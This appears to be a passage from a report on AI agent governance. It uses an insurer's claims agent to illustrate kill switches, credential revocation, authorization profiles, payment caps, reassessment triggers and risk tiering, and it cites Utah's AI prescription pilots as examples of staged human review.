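Limits also need a process for exceptions. If the payment system rejects a genuine $6,000 claim without an explanation, a handler may split it into two payments to get around the limit. OpenAI recommends telling operators which limit blocked the task and what evidence would justify an exception.

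### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

Stopping an agent ends its current work, while revoking its access prevents its credentials from working in future. The insurer has to do both.

| What the insurer does | What ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the agent | Its planning and new requests | Payments already with the bank, and anyone using a copied credential |
| Revokes its credentials | New requests that use them | Work that other systems have already accepted |

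Suppose an attacker copies the agent's payment credential, and the insurer stops the agent without revoking the credential. The agent normally takes 400 actions in an eight-hour day, or 50 an hour. An attacker making $5,000 payments at that rate could take $250,000 if the credential stays valid for another hour, but about $20,000 if it expires after five minutes. The insurer still needs the cap because an attacker might work faster.

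Revoking access alone can leave a task half-finished. The agent may have paid a claim but not recorded the payment, and a handler could then pay it again. After both steps, someone has to check what the agent completed, cancel any held payments and find out whether data left the company.

OpenAI recommends removing only the capability that creates the risk, so the insurer might suspend payments but let document requests continue. It also recommends limiting automated responses to containment measures that people have approved in advance. For example, software could freeze payments at 3 a.m., but a person should decide when to resume them.

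Microsoft advises companies to decide in advance how to disable an agent, and to run drills if the agent supports critical operations. In its drill, the insurer should stop the agent and then try to make a payment with the agent's old credential, because a dashboard showing "agent stopped" does not prove that the bank will refuse the payment.

Retiring an agent requires the same care. Subbarayalu gives the example of a marketing agent that can still read customer data three months after its campaign ended because nobody shut it down.

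### Writing an agent's authority down

The insurer also needs a record of what the agent may do and who agreed to it. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook published in May with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes a form called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). Each profile covers one agent system in one workflow and has seven sections.

| Section | What it records | Possible entry for the claims agent |
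|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Purpose, boundaries and owner | Handles home and car claims; belongs to the head of claims |
| B. Operating context | Systems, users, data and jurisdictions | Claims database, mail and payment systems; medical data |
| C. Authority and consequential events | What the agent may do freely, on conditions or never | Pays up to $1,000 alone; never deletes a file |
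| D. Controls and enforcement | How the system enforces each boundary | The payment system refuses larger payments |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Test results, and the results required for more authority | The error rate that would justify a higher limit |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What has gone wrong and what has changed | A new model on 3 May |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Who approved the agent, and when they will review it | Head of claims and chief risk officer; every six months |

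Section C includes a register of actions with serious consequences. For each action, the company records why it matters, whether it is reversible, what check it must pass, who approves it and where to send problems. The World Economic Forum accepts fixed software rules in place of a human check, particularly at large scale, but it does not want any critical boundary to depend solely on oversight by AI.

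The company completes the profile in three phases. It designs the controls, tests them in an environment where the agent can do no permanent harm, and monitors the agent in use. The agent starts with conservative permissions and gets more authority only if it passes a promotion gate, meaning that it has produced the required results and the responsible people have signed a new approval.

The profile's main weakness is that it can differ from the agent's actual permissions. A signed limit of $1,000 has no effect if the payment system still allows $5,000. The World Economic Forum hopes companies will eventually write profiles in a form that software can enforce directly. Until then, the insurer should regularly compare the profile with the settings in its payment system and database.

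The World Economic Forum also leaves each organisation to decide how much evidence a promotion requires. Utah's experiment with AI prescriptions is a useful example because it specifies numbers.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of physician review:

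1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the middle stage as covering 500 patients, which would end it with the 600th patient, and the physician reviews as daily.

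The pilot combines all three responses to a high-risk agent. It forbids oral medicines and excludes severe acne, starts with human approval, and later relies on limits. The most important limit is probably that the AI can only choose from preapproved treatments for the skin. A wrong choice could still irritate someone's face, but the AI cannot invent a dangerous prescription.

A run of 100 correct prescriptions rules out error rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, if cases are independent. When the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At an error rate of 3%, the chance of 100 correct cases is 0.97^100, or slightly under 5%. Dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same limit.

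| Cases reviewed, with no errors | Error rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3% |
| 250 | Above 1.2% |
| 500 | Above 0.6% |
| 1,250 | Above 0.24% |

If the error rate were 3%, the next 400 patients would receive about 12 wrong prescriptions, and physicians would see them only after the AI had issued them. That may be tolerable for a mild cream, but it would be much less acceptable for a heart medicine.

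The 3% figure also depends on the physician catching every error. If the physician catches only half, finding no errors in 100 cases rules out only error rates above about 6%. A danger that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in the first 100.

Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. If the rate were exactly 96%, a physician would disagree with about four of the first 100 prescriptions and would have a less than 2% chance of agreeing with all of them. If reviewers found four errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 9%. The reviewers need to define an error before they start counting, because two doctors may reasonably choose different creams and a disagreement is not necessarily an error.

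An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for diabetes and depression. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Reviewing more cases than in the later pilot makes sense because a mistake with some of these drugs could do more harm than a mistake with an acne cream.

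Besides a patient count, a promotion gate needs a required result, such as no harmful prescriptions among the 100 patients, and a decision about what happens if the AI doesn't achieve it.

Utah's agreement with Nolla Health, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also limits the company to the services in its proposal. Any amendment, including one that changes the AI's authority, needs written approval signed by all parties. The company's terms of service may not disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs.

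Such terms help prevent an agent's role from expanding gradually. Health law professor Michelle Mello warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use of AI in healthcare can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone first planned. Requiring a signature for each expansion makes it a deliberate decision, although people may still approve expansions they shouldn't.

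By the same arithmetic, the insurer would need about 600 payments without an error to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 200 are wrong. An agent with an error rate of exactly one in 200 would pass this test only 5% of the time, so an agent needs a much lower error rate to have a good chance of passing. Even 600 correct payments would be no evidence about attacks, because a criminal can wait until the handler has stopped checking.

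### Changes that require a new score

A score describes an agent at one moment. OpenAI recommends a new review when an agent gains tools, data or autonomy, or starts running in a different environment. The World Economic Forum also recommends one after an incident, when the agent enters a new jurisdiction, or when its behavior gradually changes (drift).

| Change | Example at the insurer | What to check again |
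|---|---|---|
| A new tool or action | The mail tool can now send attachments | Whether files can leave the company |
| New data | The agent can read settlement limits | Whether it can disclose them to claimants |
| More autonomy | Handlers stop approving small payments | The most it can pay before anyone intervenes |
| A new model or prompt | The supplier replaces the model | Error rates and resistance to prompt injection |
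| A new setting | The insurer starts selling policies in France | Privacy law and the rules on automated decisions |
| An incident or drift | Rejections under one clause double | Past cases and the limits that failed |
| Weaker human review | Approvals take seconds instead of minutes | Whether the gate still counts |

The last change is easy to miss because nobody makes it on purpose. In a scenario from Subbarayalu, a compliance team approves 40 of an agent's messages a day, and the average review falls from four minutes to 22 seconds over six months. The agent then operates with much less supervision, even though no setting has changed and nobody has broken a rule.

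The World Economic Forum's test for a full reassessment is whether a change affects what the agent may do in practice. Adding a free-text field to a letter template should trigger one, but reassessing the agent after a typo correction would be wasteful.

The insurer should make it easier to reduce the agent's authority than to increase it. A handler who sees three suspicious payments should be able to suspend all payments immediately, while raising the cap should require evidence and two signatures. Subbarayalu recommends that leaders decide before an incident what will trigger a reduction or suspension.

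### The claims agent with limits

The insurer can now choose a response for each of the agent's 400 daily actions. Suppose 30 of the 40 payments are for $1,000 or less, average $500, and go to accounts already on record.

| Action | Number a day | Response | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document requests from a template | 150 | Bound | Contacts on record; at most 200 a day |
| Free-text letters, including refusals | 50 | Approve | A handler reads each letter |
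| Payments up to $1,000 to accounts on record | 30 | Bound | Held for four hours; policyholder notified; $20,000 in any 24 hours |
| Other payments | 10 | Approve | A handler checks the evidence and the account |
| Notes and records of incoming documents | 130 | Bound | The agent can only append, and no software acts on the notes |
| Changes to fault, coverage, bank or contact details | 30 | Approve | The change stays staged until a handler accepts it |
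| Overwriting or deleting records | 0 | Forbid | The agent has no permission to do it |

Handlers would check 90 actions a day, which would take four and a half hours at three minutes each. The longer reviews of 15 full or partial refusals would take just under four more hours, so the insurer would need about one full-time handler. Checking all 400 actions would take 20 hours, even without the longer reviews.

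The insurer could also match small payments to approved claims, but this would add little if the agent approves those claims itself. Asking the policyholder can help because they may know whether the repair happened, unless they are committing the fraud. The insurer therefore still needs the cap.

The most an attacker could take through unapproved payments falls from $2 million to $20,000 a day, or from $28 million to $280,000 over two weeks. An attacker who did not interfere with the $15,000 of genuine daily payments could take $5,000 a day, or $70,000 over two weeks. The agent can still read medical details, so the insurer should also give it a separate credential for each claim.

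The four scoring rules treat these improvements very differently.

| Rule | Without the limits | With the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score (ARC) | Tier 3 | Tier 3, because the agent still reads regulated data |
| Product (CBRA) | 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 | 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 |
| Likelihood and impact (IMDA) | No tier | No tier, but less impact |
| Forbidden combination (Meta) | Forbidden without supervision | Permitted only if the limits count as reliable validation |

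The CBRA scores of 2 are judgements, and another assessor might leave autonomy at 3 because nobody approves most of the agent's actions. The agent still moves up to $20,000 a day without approval, so it should stay in Tier 3. If handlers approved all 40 payments, a lower tier would be defensible, but they would spend another hour and a half a day on approvals.

### Whether controls should lower the tier

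A good argument for letting controls lower an agent's tier is that managers have less reason to pay for a cap if the agent stays in Tier 3 whatever the insurer does. The World Economic Forum also puts designing the controls before the final risk classification, because how dangerous an agent is depends heavily on its tools and the checks on its actions.

An agent's tier determines which controls it must have, so moving an agent to a lower tier because it has a control can remove the requirement for that control. Suppose Tier 3 requires a daily cap on payouts and Tier 2 does not. An insurer caps an agent's daily payouts and moves it from Tier 3 to Tier 2. A year later, a new manager sees that Tier 2 agents don't need a cap and removes it. The agent could then pay out $2 million a day while still labeled Tier 2.

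The insurer can avoid this by distinguishing between removing a power and limiting it. An agent loses the power to pay if it has no payment permission or can only prepare payments for a handler who really checks them, and either change can justify a lower tier. An agent capped at $20,000 a day can still pay, so the cap should lower its recorded remaining risk but not its tier. A very small limit, such as a prepaid balance of $500, can be an exception if the agent cannot refill the balance or sign contracts.

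The insurer would therefore record that the claims agent is Tier 3 and that it could lose at most $20,000 through unapproved payments in any 24 hours. The tier determines who must approve the agent and which controls they may not remove. The maximum loss helps the approvers decide whether to let the agent run. IMDA likewise says an organisation must explicitly judge whether the residual risk, the risk left after controls, is tolerable, since some risk always remains.

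There is little evidence that tiering itself reduces incidents. Dayos retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but IMDA's account gives no error rate before or after the change. The World Economic Forum lists lower operational risk as an intended outcome but provides no incident data to support this. Subbarayalu proposes measuring how often people reverse an agent's actions and how quickly they detect violations, but reports no results from companies that have used these measures.

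A useful test would be to introduce tiers in some departments before others and compare losses per 10,000 actions. The tasks compared would have to be similar, because Tier 3 agents do riskier work and could have more incidents even if the tiers help. All departments should also count incidents the same way, since a department that starts monitoring its agents more closely will find more mistakes.

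The case for individual limits is stronger than the case for tiers because it depends less on how people behave. If the bank refuses to send more than $20,000 in 24 hours, the agent cannot send more, whether or not anyone has assigned it a tier. A tier helps only if it leads someone to set that limit and keep it in place.
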